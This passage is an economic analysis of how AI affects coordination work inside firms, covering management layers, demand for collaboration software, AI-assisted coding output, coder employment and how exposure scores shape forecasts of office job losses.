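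Block's profit growth is evidence that it was not in distress, but weaker evidence against ordinary cost cutting, since profitable companies also cut staff to raise profits. Dorsey and Botha acknowledge this risk in general, writing that a company without a deep understanding of something difficult will use AI only to cut staff and will enjoy better margins for a few quarters. The public record at Block includes a very large job cut and a plan to automate coordination, but no measurement yet of whether the plan has succeeded.

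### Larger teams and bigger jobs

Block is an extreme case of a much more common reduction in management. Fortune reported in April 2026 that the average American manager had 12 direct reports, after three years of heavy cuts to middle management. It described AI as both a cause of the change and a justification for it. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites a figure from the consultancy Korn Ferry that around 41 per cent of employees said their companies had trimmed management layers in the previous year. *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025) names Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey among the companies removing layers, merging departments and using AI agents for routine work.

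The timing suggests that AI was not the original reason. The three years began in about spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when no AI system could have run a team or kept track of a department. Companies were also trying to cut costs and bureaucracy. AI may explain why the cuts continued, or why companies have not reversed them, better than why they began. The Korn Ferry figure doesn't show which reason applied, because employees may not know why their company cut a layer. It is also a share of employees, so a few very large employers could account for much of it.

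If AI had erased or automated enough coordination, the remaining managers could run larger teams without more work. A survey by Betterworks, which sells performance-management software, suggests that this has not happened. Betterworks surveyed 521 human resources and business leaders in the United States and Britain, according to *Managers face heavier workloads as AI adds pressure* (Lagonsin, 2026). More than 80 per cent said the manager's role had grown over the past three years, and 47 per cent said managers led larger teams than three years earlier.

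Some of the growth in managers' work is new coordination. In the survey, 78 per cent said their managers oversaw people who used AI tools, AI agents or both, and 82 per cent said that planning AI-enabled work and staffing had become more important. Respondents also said that existing duties mattered more than before, including coaching (86 per cent), leading people through change (86 per cent) and developing employees (85 per cent). Some of that demand may come from the job cuts, since staff who have lost colleagues or changed teams need more explanation and reassurance.

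The survey is good evidence that some coordination has moved onto fewer people, but it does not measure how much. All the respondents were directors or more senior, so many of them were judging other people's jobs. They reported whether the role had grown and what had become more important, but a role can become more important without taking more time. Betterworks also benefits if companies think their managers need support.

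Even if every answer is right, total coordination may still have fallen. In the furniture company, the two remaining managers each work eight hours more a week, and both would truthfully say their job had grown. Yet managers now spend a total of 96 hours a week on the sales staff, down from 120. To find the change in coordination, a researcher would need to know the number of managers and the load on each one, and count the work that managers passed down to their staff.

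Those 96 hours could also be too few. A manager with twelve people who each still need five hours would have to work 60 hours a week. If she works 48, each person gets four hours, and the shortfall may cause mistakes that somebody has to fix later. The company could easily count the missing hours as saved when some of the work was only delayed.

### Questions that colleagues no longer ask

The best sign that AI has erased coordination inside existing teams is that many workers take small questions to it instead of to a teammate. BetterUp, a coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed just over 1,000 full-time American desk workers. According to SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026), 83 per cent said that AI had replaced a teammate as the place to look something up quickly, while 37 per cent said it had replaced one for everyday chats and catch-ups. Only 20 per cent habitually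 went to AI instead of their colleagues, but 49 per cent said that teammates came to them less often because those teammates asked AI first.

When a clerk asks an AI system instead of a colleague how to code an invoice, the colleague doesn't have to stop and answer. This removes one piece of coordination between them, though they still work together.

The survey seems to conflict with Microsoft's Copilot trial of 2023 and 2024, which detected no change in how many email conversations people replied to. Both may be right, because people often ask quick questions in chat or in person, which an email count would miss, and AI assistants have improved a great deal since the trial. The survey also relies on people's impressions, unlike the trial, which recorded what they did.

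The hours involved are probably small. Somebody who answers three five-minute questions a day spends an hour and a quarter a week on them, or about 3 per cent of a 40-hour week. The survey's percentages count people who noticed a change, so they don't show how many fewer questions people ask. They also leave out time spent on wrong answers. If the AI codes an invoice wrongly, the colleague the clerk would have asked may have to find and correct the error, which can take longer than answering the question.

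Asking colleagues questions also shows people who knows what, and a manager who hears the same question from four people learns that a process is confusing. SmarterArticles notes that 71 per cent of daily AI users in the survey described their team as highly specialised, compared with 56 per cent of infrequent users. The researchers thought this was a false impression from working with a tool that seems to know everything. If so, people may find it harder to choose the right colleague when they need one.

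A manager at a building materials company said that "no one really asks me anything anymore" because they ask Copilot, according to a Harvard Business Review article of November 2026 quoted by SmarterArticles. His account and those of the overloaded managers in the Betterworks survey can both be true, because short factual questions are the first to move to AI. Managers still handle coaching, disputes and explaining reorganisations, and may now do so for twelve people instead of eight.

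## Demand for collaboration tools, internal software and AI coding

Companies buy chat, ticketing, scheduling and reporting software because their people have to coordinate, so demand for it, and for the code behind it, depends on headcount. When a clerk asks an AI system instead of a colleague how to code an invoice, the company's chat tool handles one fewer message. If the company then employs fewer clerks, it needs fewer accounts. If AI shrinks office staff, demand for software will fall somewhat too, and so will the amount of coding work available to AI systems.

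The usual reply is that when code gets cheaper, buyers will want software they could not afford before, and that AI agents need software too. Weighing the two sides requires rough estimates of how much software serves coordination and how much more software buyers want when its price falls.

### Software in the national accounts

The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* sorts American businesses' software investment by how they get the software. Packaged software is ready-made and sold to many customers, a contractor writes custom software for one client, and a firm writes own-account software for itself.

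| Billions of dollars | 1985 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged | 4.9 | 334.6 |
| Custom | 7.7 | about 295 |
| Own-account | 11.2 | 97.4 |

The 2024 figure for custom software is in 2017 prices, while the others are in current prices. If custom software prices rose 10 per cent between 2017 and 2024, the figure would be about $324 billion in current prices, and the 2024 total would be about $730 billion.

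Own-account software, which firms develop for their own use, fell from almost half of US software investment in 1985 to about 13 per cent in 2024. AI coding tools had not reversed this decline by 2024, since own-account investment rose by 16 per cent over the previous two years while investment in packaged software rose by 20 per cent. But the way the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) values own-account software could hide a return to in-house development.

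Nobody sells own-account software, so it has no market price. BEA adds up what it costs to make. Santiago Calderón and Rassier (2022), in *Valuing the U.S. Data Economy Using Machine Learning and Online Job Postings*, apply the same method to data and write it in a general form:

cost = α × (share of time spent × average wage × number of employees), summed over occupations

The markup α covers benefits, equipment, and purchased goods and services. For software, BEA uses the wages of programmers, systems analysts, software developers and testers.

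Suppose the furniture company has two developers who earn $100,000 each and spend half their time writing internal programs. Their wages for that work total $100,000, which the accounts record as a $180,000 investment after a markup of 1.8. If AI lets one developer write the same programs, the recorded investment drops to $90,000, unless BEA raises the markup to reflect what the company pays for AI. If the head of sales builds a tool herself with an AI agent, the accounts record nothing, because her occupation is not on the list. Official figures could therefore show own-account software shrinking while companies write more of it.

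The method may already miss much of the work that goes into making software and data. Santiago Calderón and Rassier cite a study of European Union countries which found that the measures left out about 43 per cent of this employment.

Subscriptions are a bigger gap for collaboration tools, because the accounts treat a program rented by the month as an intermediate input, not as investment. When a customer replaces a program on its own computers with the maker's online version, the spending can move from investment to intermediate input even though staff use the same software. Atlassian's customers are making this switch. The company expects its online business to grow by about 26 per cent this financial year and sales of the version that customers run themselves to fall by about 16 per cent (Ehsan, 2026, *Atlassian Says Cloud Growth Is About to Slow More Than Expected*). The $730 billion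 therefore leaves out much of the software most exposed to a fall in headcount.

### How much of it serves coordination

BEA classifies software by who makes it, not by what it is used for, so any estimate of the share used for coordination is a guess. The low figures below cover programs used almost entirely for coordination, such as chat, ticketing and scheduling. The high figures add part of the cost of general office software and of the approval and reporting functions in finance and personnel systems.

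| | 2024 investment | Guess at the share serving coordination | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged | $335 billion | 10–30% | $33–100 billion |
| Custom | $295 billion | 5–15% | $15–44 billion |
| Own-account | $97 billion | 10–30% | $10–29 billion |
| Total | $727 billion | 8–24% | $58–174 billion |

These shares are lower than the quarter to half of working time that office workers spend communicating, because much software spending goes to things like billing systems and the programs inside products. Including subscriptions would probably raise them.

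If every employer halved its office staff and this spending fell in proportion, software investment would drop by $29–87 billion, or 4–12 per cent. Packaged software investment rose by $33 billion in 2024, so one to three years of ordinary growth could offset the whole loss. Rising software sales are therefore weak evidence that the loss isn't happening.

Headcount also affects demand for some software that has nothing to do with coordination. A company that dismisses a designer cancels her chat account and also her design program, which she would have needed even without colleagues.

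### The fall in software shares

On 2 February 2026, Anthropic released a plug-in that lets its Claude Cowork software review contracts and draft non-disclosure agreements. Technology companies lost $285 billion in market value within 24 hours, according to *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026). (SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent online.) In late March, software shares were still about 8 per cent below their level at the end of January.

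The investors in Kahn's account expected companies to use AI in place of specialised programs, or to have AI write replacements for them. Either could happen without anyone losing a job. The furniture company could replace its meeting tool with one it made itself and still have all seven people in the meeting. So the fall in share prices is weak evidence about how much coordination work AI would erase, even if investors were right about the software business.

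Share prices have also moved too much since then to be a good gauge of office employment, which changes slowly. Atlassian's shares traded at $106.90 on 6 August and $204.10 on 29 October, then fell to $154 after hours on 5 November, when the company forecast slower growth. Globes' *Layoffs and AI agents lift monday.com 80% since April* (2026) reports that shares in monday.com, which sells project-management software, rose 80 per cent between April and late October. They were still down about 40 per cent for the year in November.

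### Seats as a test

Seat-based pricing, which charges for each human user, offers a more direct test because the seller's revenue falls when its customers cut staff. Atlassian is a useful case because much of what its best-known products do would be pointless for one person working alone. Jira tracks who is doing which task, and Confluence stores documents that teams share.

Atlassian's revenue rose 26 per cent to $6.57 billion in the financial year to June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian stock skyrockets more than 30% as cloud growth roars back* (2026). In February the company forecast 23 per cent growth for its online business, which then grew 31 per cent in both the June and September quarters. The company forecast about 27 per cent for the following quarter. Ehsan attributes most of the expected slowdown to tougher comparisons with the previous year and to how contracts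 divide revenue between products.

Monday.com's quarterly revenue grew by 19 per cent, Shiri Habib-Valdhorn (2026) reported in Globes in November. The company expects growth of about 14 per cent in the final quarter of the year and attributes the slowdown to investment and the shift to AI (EconoTimes, *monday.com Targets $380 Million to $382 Million in Fiscal 2026's Final Quarter*, 2026). In July it cut about 620 jobs, a fifth of its staff, and flattened its management (Constantin, *Monday.com is cutting 20 percent of its workforce*, 2026). The slowdown could mean that customers need less coordination software, or that they prefer the software of Atlassian, a larger rival.

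Revenue from collaboration tools can rise even if the number of users falls. Atlassian reported early in 2026 that its net revenue retention was above 120 per cent, meaning that existing online customers spent over 20 per cent more than a year before. It attributed this to more users, more products and upgrades. Spending would also rise by 20 per cent if customers had 10 per cent fewer users and spent a third more on each.

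Atlassian's published data on seats point to growth. It says customers that use AI coding tools add paid Jira seats at a rate "approximately 5% higher" than others, which could mean 10.5 or 15 per cent if the others grew by 10 per cent. Atlassian told shareholders in August 2026 that customers that connect AI agents to its products also add seats faster. But companies that are hiring are probably more likely to experiment with AI, so neither comparison shows that AI caused the faster growth. Atlassian also chose which comparisons to publish.

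The main weakness of the test is that most customers have not yet cut staff because of AI. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) reports on a form that New York State employers must file before mass layoffs. Since March 2025 the form has had a box to tick if AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company had ticked it, and its layoffs covered 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies have reasons not to tick the box, and slower hiring would not appear on the form. Still, if employers have not let many people go, there is little reason to expect seat counts to have fallen.

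Layoffs at companies like Intuit, which makes accounting software, might provide a proper test of how cutting coordination work affects demand for collaboration tools. In May 2026 Intuit announced about 3,000 job cuts aimed at "coordination-heavy roles" and excess layers of management, and its chief executive said AI had nothing to do with them. A software seller could compare the seats such a customer gave up with the jobs it cut. If the customer gave up more than one seat per job cut, the remaining staff were coordinating less too. If it gave up fewer, something else was creating demand, perhaps accounts for AI agents.

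### Charging for use

Sellers are already making the test harder to run by charging for AI use as well as for seats. Atlassian has kept seat-based pricing but also lets customers pay by consumption, according to MarketBeat (2026). Atlassian reported that customers' use of AI credits for Rovo, its AI assistant, was growing by over 20 per cent a month in the spring. At that pace, use would grow almost ninefold in a year.

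Suppose the furniture company pays $10 a month for each of 100 users. If it halves its staff, the monthly bill drops from $1,000 to $500. If the remaining 50 people and their agents also use $10 of AI credits per person each month, the bill returns to $1,000. The seller's revenue is unchanged, although half the coordination that the tool supported may have disappeared.

Agents create some coordination work that needs software. Atlassian's August letter describes keeping track of what each agent did, and what needs review, as "its own coordination problem", and the company now sells a screen for it. In the June quarter, the number of Jira tasks and Confluence pages that arrived through its connection for agents nearly quadrupled, and 98 per cent of the people who used that connection also opened Jira themselves in the same month. This suggests that, for now, agents are adding to human use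 of these tools more than replacing it, but the 98 per cent figure covers only people who still have an account. It would be just as high if a customer had dismissed half its staff and given agents to the rest.

### Building instead of buying

If companies write their own tools, software vendors can lose revenue while demand for code rises. One vendor's meeting tool might serve 1,000 companies. If each company builds its own, people or AI systems write the same kind of program 1,000 times.

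Kahn uses Coase's theory of transaction costs to help explain when companies will build their own software. Under this theory, firms tend to buy standard products, which are easy to describe in a contract, and to make things themselves when their needs are unusual or change quickly. Most companies will probably keep buying accounting and personnel systems, which are fairly standard, but they might build a small tool that matches one team's habits.

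The economist Oliver Hart told Kahn that AI encourages companies both to buy software and to build their own. AI makes it cheaper for vendors to tailor a product to each customer, which favours buying. But vendors that lock in customers' data and charge to release it give those customers a reason to build. Some customers may build a little only so they can threaten to leave when the contract comes up for renewal. James Cortada, a historian of computing who worked for years at IBM, thinks using AI to rewrite something like a payroll system is too risky for companies.

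Klarna, the Swedish payments company that became the standard example of a firm replacing its software with AI, actually swapped some bought software for a mixture of bought and home-made software. In 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it had shut down Salesforce, which held its customer records, and was about to do the same with Workday, which held its personnel records. In 2025 he explained that no language model had replaced them. Klarna had gathered data from many separate systems into one internal system, which ran partly on a database bought from another company, and had used an AI coding tool to build ways of working with it. He doubted that most companies would do the same. The case has little to do with eliminating coordination work, because the programs mostly kept records of customers and employees, which a company needs however few people it has.

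Earlier tools that let people do specialists' work themselves did not always shrink the industry. After desktop publishing arrived, Kahn notes, employment in American printing rose to a peak of about 680,000 in 1998. Typesetters lost their jobs, but more people could open print shops, and competition then cut the shops' profits. Lorenz Ekerdt, an economist at Stony Brook University, expects the firms that make software now to keep making it, because they already have the processes for checking, securing and maintaining it. The long shift since 1985 away from software that firms write for their own use supports his view, though nobody had AI coding agents for most of that time.

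### More code and a little more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds that activity on GitHub grew steadily from 2019 to 2024 and then sped up sharply early in 2025, both in new public projects and in changes merged into existing ones. By early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had signed more than 5 per cent of all batches of code saved to public projects. The true share of AI code is higher, since developers often save it under their own names.

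The three economists followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers to find out whether faster coding produces more finished software. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: those that complete lines as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

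| Measure of output | Increase after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17-fold |
| Batches of code saved ("commits") | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Versions released to users | 30% |

These estimates are observational, and keen developers may have adopted the tools just as they were about to do more. But adopters and their matches were on similar paths beforehand, and the results for the first generation agreed with a field experiment.

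Output shrinks at each step because people still have to review changes, combine them and decide when to release a new version. In the researchers' model, each step combines the previous step's output with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). Their estimates imply that if AI only wrote code, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by about 9 per cent. Tools that only complete lines raised releases by 10 per cent, so by that measure faster coding had already raised releases nearly as much as it could. Further gains came from agents that also did some of the later steps.

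Several of those later steps are coordination, such as reviewing a colleague's changes. A team that writes far more code has more to review and more tasks to track, which may be why customers with AI coding tools buy more Jira seats. That extra demand would end if people stopped doing the reviews.

It isn't clear that buyers wanted the extra software. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps got no more total use in their first three months than earlier releases had, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang cannot tell whether the new apps were poor or users didn't find them. Their data also leave out software that companies use internally. An analyst who builds a tool for her own report will use it, so internal demand may be stronger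 than demand in the app stores.

Some demand for code does not depend on headcount. According to Cortada, companies have taken four decades to move from COBOL, a programming language from the mainframe era, to more modern languages. A bank that halved its staff would still process its customers' payments with the same ageing program. Cheaper coding makes replacing such programs affordable, and AI agents can do a growing share of the work. However, rewriting an old system is a one-off job, so a rush of these projects would be a poor guide to how much code companies will want each year afterwards.

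### What has happened to developers' jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that demand for software engineers may rise. They think demand for software is highly price elastic and that AI is a poor substitute for engineers, who decide what to build and are accountable for the result. Under the Hicks-Marshall rules, those two conditions together raise employment. Their evidence is mainly historical. Programming jobs in the United States grew from almost none in 1950 to millions, while software became much cheaper to produce.

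The best estimate of growth in coding jobs since ChatGPT's release is less encouraging. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto studied jobs in which programming is an important skill, about 3.7 per cent of American employment. The number of these jobs grew by about 4.9 per cent a year before November 2022 and by about 1 per cent a year afterwards.

Part of that slowdown could have come from trouble in the technology industry. To account for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same proportion of coders as it grew or shrank. Actual coder employment grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly, which adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer jobs over three years. The occupations least exposed to AI showed no clear change of this kind.

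Crane and Soto don't treat the 3 points as a clean measure of AI's effect. When they made the group of coders about a quarter larger or smaller, roughly half of the estimates lost statistical significance, though nearly all stayed negative. A 2022 change in American tax law also made it more expensive to employ software developers. And firms may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve, in which case job growth would slow before anybody became more productive. Young developers seem to have suffered most. SIEPR, a research institute at Stanford, cites a notable fall in early-career employment.

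Software output can grow even with fewer coders than expected. If coders' jobs are about 9 per cent below where they would have been, and each coder finishes 30 per cent more, the economy gets about 19 per cent more software. These two numbers imply an elasticity of demand of about 0.65, if the gain fully lowered the cost of software and nothing else changed. Most coders didn't have today's tools for the whole period, and if the average gain was 15 per cent, the elasticity would be about 0.35.

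Both figures are below 1, the point at which extra sales would make up for the labor saved on each program. They are rough and cover the first few years, when Crane and Soto expect demand to respond least because businesses need time to develop new products. But they are a better starting point for a forecast than the growth of computing since 1950, which also reflects better hardware and the internet.

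### Three sources of coding demand

Suppose that, of every 100 units of software written today, 15 serve coordination between people, 80 serve customers or core work, such as billing systems and the programs in cars, and 5 serve AI agents. The 15 is within the range guessed above, and the 5 is an assumption. Now suppose companies halve their office staff, which halves the software they need for coordination, while AI halves the cost of writing software. The outcome then depends on demand for the other two kinds of software, those serving customers or core work and those serving AI agents.

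| | Coordination | Customers and core work | Agents | Total software | Spending on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 15 | 80 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Elasticity 0.1, agents need no more | 7.5 | 86 | 5 | 98 | 49 |
| Elasticity 0.65, agents need twice as much | 7.5 | 126 | 10 | 143 | 72 |
| Elasticity 1.5, agents need ten times as much | 7.5 | 226 | 50 | 284 | 142 |

In the first case, the economy writes less software even though each program costs half as much. Customers' extra demand adds about 6 units, and the smaller office staff removes 7.5. In general, the total falls when the coordination software that companies stop needing exceeds what lower prices and agents add.

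Total software is more likely to fall if staff cuts outpace the drop in the cost of software. Writing code is now extremely cheap, but if a developer finishes only 30 per cent more software, the cost of a finished program has dropped by only about 23 per cent. The next table assumes that the number of staff halves and that agents need no more software than today. It shows how elastic demand for software for customers and core work must be to keep the total from falling.

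| Coordination's share of software today | Cost of software falls by 23% | Cost of software halves |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 15% | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 24% | 0.60 | 0.23 |

With elasticities of 0.35 to 0.65, total software can fall in the left-hand column if coordination's share is near the top of the range, but it cannot fall in the right-hand column. A smaller workforce can remove at most the coordination share, while the demand created by cheaper software can keep growing. A lasting fall would therefore require that customers already have most of the software they want.

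Spending on software falls much more easily than the amount written. If the cost of writing software halves, the economy must write twice as much to spend the same. That requires a price elasticity of demand of about 1.23 if agents' needs don't grow. Even if no company cut staff, the elasticity would have to be about 1.17. The loss of coordination work therefore matters much less for developers' pay and the revenue of companies that sell AI coding than how strongly buyers respond to lower prices.

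The agents' share is the hardest to forecast. If it grew tenfold, it would add 45 units, six times the loss from halving the office staff. Calls to Atlassian's products through its agent connection rose by more than 400 per cent in one quarter, but an agent can call the same program repeatedly without anybody writing new code. How much new software agents need also depends on how companies divide the work. An agent that does a whole job needs no program to pass the work along, but agents that belong to different companies need one to pass work between them.

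## What this changes in forecasts of job losses

Forecasts of how many office jobs AI will remove usually start from an exposure measure. As the sales report showed, such a measure leaves out the coordination work that automation erases, which makes the forecast of losses too low, and the coordination work that it creates, which makes the forecast too high. There is enough evidence to estimate the first error roughly, but very little on the second.

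### How researchers score exposure

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from the O*NET database. For each task, they asked whether a language model would at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. Human raters and an early version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, both answered the question, using three labels:

- E0, if the model saves little time or makes the result worse;
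- E1, if the model alone would halve the time;
- E2, if it would do so only with extra software built around it.

They then gave each occupation three scores. α counts only E1 tasks, β also counts E2 tasks at half weight, and ζ counts both in full. Based on the human ratings, the average occupation scored 0.14 on α, 0.30 on β and 0.46 on ζ.

The share of American workers with more than half of their tasks exposed depends heavily on the score used. It is 3 per cent if only the model counts, and 49 per cent if all the software that companies could build around it counts too. The familiar figure of 19 per cent comes from β, which counts an E2 task as half.

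In 2026 Anthropic published a successor called observed exposure, which measures the tasks that people already give to AI at work. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It counts fully when Claude does the whole task and half when Claude helps a person do it. Anthropic weights each task by the share of working time it takes.

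By the β measure, AI could speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but observed exposure shows Claude covering only 33 per cent. Observed exposure also agrees slightly better with official forecasts. For every 10 points of extra observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected job growth between 2024 and 2034 is 0.6 points lower, while β alone shows no such link. This is weak support, because those projections are forecasts, and Anthropic notes that earlier ones predicted little beyond what extending past trends would.

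### What the scores leave out

Suppose the furniture company's analyst has four tasks of equal weight. AI takes over the analysis, and the company no longer employs the colleagues she used to brief.

| Task | β score | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the month's orders | 1 | AI does it |
| Find an hour when everybody is free | 0.5 | Nobody does it |
| Discuss the findings with colleagues | 0 | Nobody does it |
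| Recommend a price for the desks | 0 | A person does it |
| Check the AI system's totals | Not listed | A person does it |

Her job scores 0.375, although three of its four tasks have gone and a new one has arrived.

Eloundou and colleagues saw part of this problem. They reported that both the human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble scoring tasks such as meetings and negotiations, where AI could help only if several people changed their habits. Those tasks are mostly coordination, so the scores are probably least reliable for coordination work. The raters also judged most activities without knowing which occupation they belonged to, even though the same activity can be core work in one job and coordination in another. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if splitting jobs into tasks misrepresents how people work.

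Observed exposure does not solve the problem. Records of Claude use include requests to summarise a meeting, but a meeting that is no longer held leaves no record. The measure gives assisted tasks half weight because a person is still involved, but it does not add the time that person spends checking the result.

Better scores for each occupation would not be enough either, because the demand for one occupation often depends on what happens to others. A recruiter's score reflects how much of recruiting AI can do, but her job depends just as much on how many people her company hires.

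### What Amodei and McCrory assume about coordination

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast of office job losses in May 2025. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. He repeated the prediction about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay, Fortune (2026) reported.

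Amodei did not mention coordination, but the two parts of his forecast are hard to reconcile without further job losses. In the payroll records used in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), people aged 22 to 25 held less than 10 per cent of jobs, and about 57 per cent of these young workers were in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. If the same shares applied to all 163.5 million Americans in work, people in this age group would hold at most about 9.3 million exposed jobs. If half of those jobs disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise by about 2.7 points, from 4.2 per cent in June 2026 to about 7 per cent.

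For unemployment to reach 10 per cent, about five million other people would have to lose their jobs, or slightly more than one for each entry-level job lost. If each manager supervises eight juniors, losing 4.7 million juniors would remove the work of about 0.6 million managers. If losses followed the proportional case of the 100-worker firm, where automating 30 jobs removes another 20, unemployment would reach about 9 per cent. So the loss of coordination work could account for many of the additional job losses, but probably not all of them. Amodei may also count many people over 25 as entry-level workers, or expect AI to replace more senior staff too.

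In May 2026, a year after his original forecast, Amodei sounded more optimistic. He said the last 10 per cent of a job expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Amodei was recalling arguments by Alex Imas and by Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo.

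The remark assumes that everybody keeps their job, which requires customers to buy ten times as much. Suppose wages are half of a firm's costs and the AI is free. Cutting the labour needed for each unit by 90 per cent lowers the price by 45 per cent. With a price elasticity of demand of 1, sales rise by 82 per cent, and the firm needs 18 of its original 100 workers. The remark also assumes that the remaining tenth of the work can grow, which is true of advising clients but not of keeping colleagues informed.

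Amodei qualified the remark, saying that companies can choose between doing the same with fewer resources and doing more with the same resources, and that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies. The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture* quotes another comment, in which he said that automation eventually gets close to 100 per cent and "then you have to find something else for them to do". His optimistic and pessimistic forecasts therefore describe different choices by companies and different stages of automation.

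Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, made a much milder forecast in July 2026. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," he wrote, at least not because of AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports his reasons, which are that Claude does not handle all the tasks in any O*NET occupation and that complex work still needs people to direct AI systems and catch their mistakes.

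McCrory relies on new coordination to keep people employed, which is reasonable over one year. But his point about O*NET is weaker for coordination work, because an assistant who arranges meetings for seven people can lose her job without AI doing any of her tasks if the company no longer employs those seven. McCrory's forecast covers one year and Amodei's up to five, so both could be right.

### Corrections in each direction

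The main reason to raise forecasts of job losses is that supporting work disappears along with core work, as in the 100-worker firm. Some of it may disappear before anyone loses a job, because the amount of recruiting, induction and training depends on how many people a company hires rather than how many it employs. If companies respond to AI by hiring fewer young people, as the payroll data suggest, recruiters and trainers will lose work first.

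The other corrections mostly reduce the forecast. The coordination floor matters most when the cuts are deep.

The amount of new coordination work depends on how reliable AI is. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere asked workers to grade AI's results on thousands of text-based tasks from their own jobs. Krass reports in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* that the results were good enough to use without edits 47 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the job category. The researchers expect 80 to 95 per cent on most such tasks by 2029. Even at 90 per cent, somebody may have to check ten results to find the bad one, so checking time can fall much more slowly than the number of mistakes.

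Demand can also grow. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) cites a 2017 study in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability that computers would take over accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation at 97 per cent or more. Employment in those services grew by 19 per cent over the next seven years. The employment figures seem to cover firms that sell these services, so part of the growth may be bookkeeping that other companies used to do themselves. The forecast was still strikingly wrong, and employment in these services had already grown for decades after companies began using accounting software.

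### The focus effect

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives another reason why exposure scores can overstate job losses. In its model, the value of a job's output is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task lowers the value of the rest. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

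Suppose a lawyer divides 30 hours equally among three tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it. Her output is the product of the three qualities, 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000. If a machine does one task at quality m, she has 15 hours for each of the other two, and output is 225m. Using the machine raises her output once m is above about 4.4, less than half her own quality of 10.

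The machine has to meet a higher standard to take over each additional task. With two automated tasks, output is 30m², which exceeds the 225m from automating one task only if the machine's quality, m, is above 7.5. Replacing the lawyer completely requires m to be above 30, because she would by then be spending all her time on the last task. A machine with a quality of 6 would therefore take over one task, and she would do the other two better. An exposure score would miss this if it judged each task separately and assumed she divided her time as before.

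The effect can make her work more valuable, and Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise under partial automation. But the firm may still need fewer lawyers, depending on how much more legal work clients want.

Automating one of several tasks that depend on each other can raise employment when one person does them all and lower it when different people do them. A lawyer's tasks on a case all contribute to the same result, so automating one makes her time on the others more valuable. An assistant who schedules the lawyers' meetings also contributes to that result, but her work is valuable only because several lawyers need to meet. If AI lets one lawyer handle the case alone, that lawyer's remaining work becomes more valuable, while the assistant's work loses all its value.

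The focus effect could even add coordination work. Gans describes a manager who spends less time on scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation. A negotiation with a timber supplier will matter as long as the firm buys timber, but one with another department over its budget will matter only as long as that department exists.

### A range for the hours

These corrections, apart from demand and the focus effect, fit a simple formula:

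net hours erased = s × q − n

Here s is coordination's share of working hours before AI, q is the part of that coordination that disappears as headcount falls, and n is new coordination. All results are shares of the original working hours and are in addition to the hours AI takes over directly, which an exposure forecast already counts.

| | s | q | n | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination barely follows headcount | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 7 per cent rise in hours |
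| Coordination follows headcount closely | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 31 per cent cut in hours |

Suppose an exposure forecast has AI taking over 30 of every 100 hours, leaving 70. People would work 77 hours with the values in the top row and 39 with those in the bottom row. Two forecasters who agree about what AI can do could therefore differ by a factor of two on how much work is left for people.

Neither the top row nor the bottom row is very likely. In the top row, AI takes over 30 of the 70 hours of core work, yet nine-tenths of the old coordination remains. That could happen only if almost all coordination depended on customers, projects and rules. In the bottom row, coordination takes 55 per cent of the week, although office workers as a whole seem to spend between a quarter and a half of their week communicating. People in that row also need only four minutes to instruct and check the AI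 for every hour of work it takes over, which would require very reliable AI.

Evidence can narrow the ranges for s and q. Communication takes a quarter to a half of the week. If a fifth of it is with customers and other outsiders, s is 0.20 to 0.40. The fifth is a guess, and counting the reports people write for colleagues could raise s.

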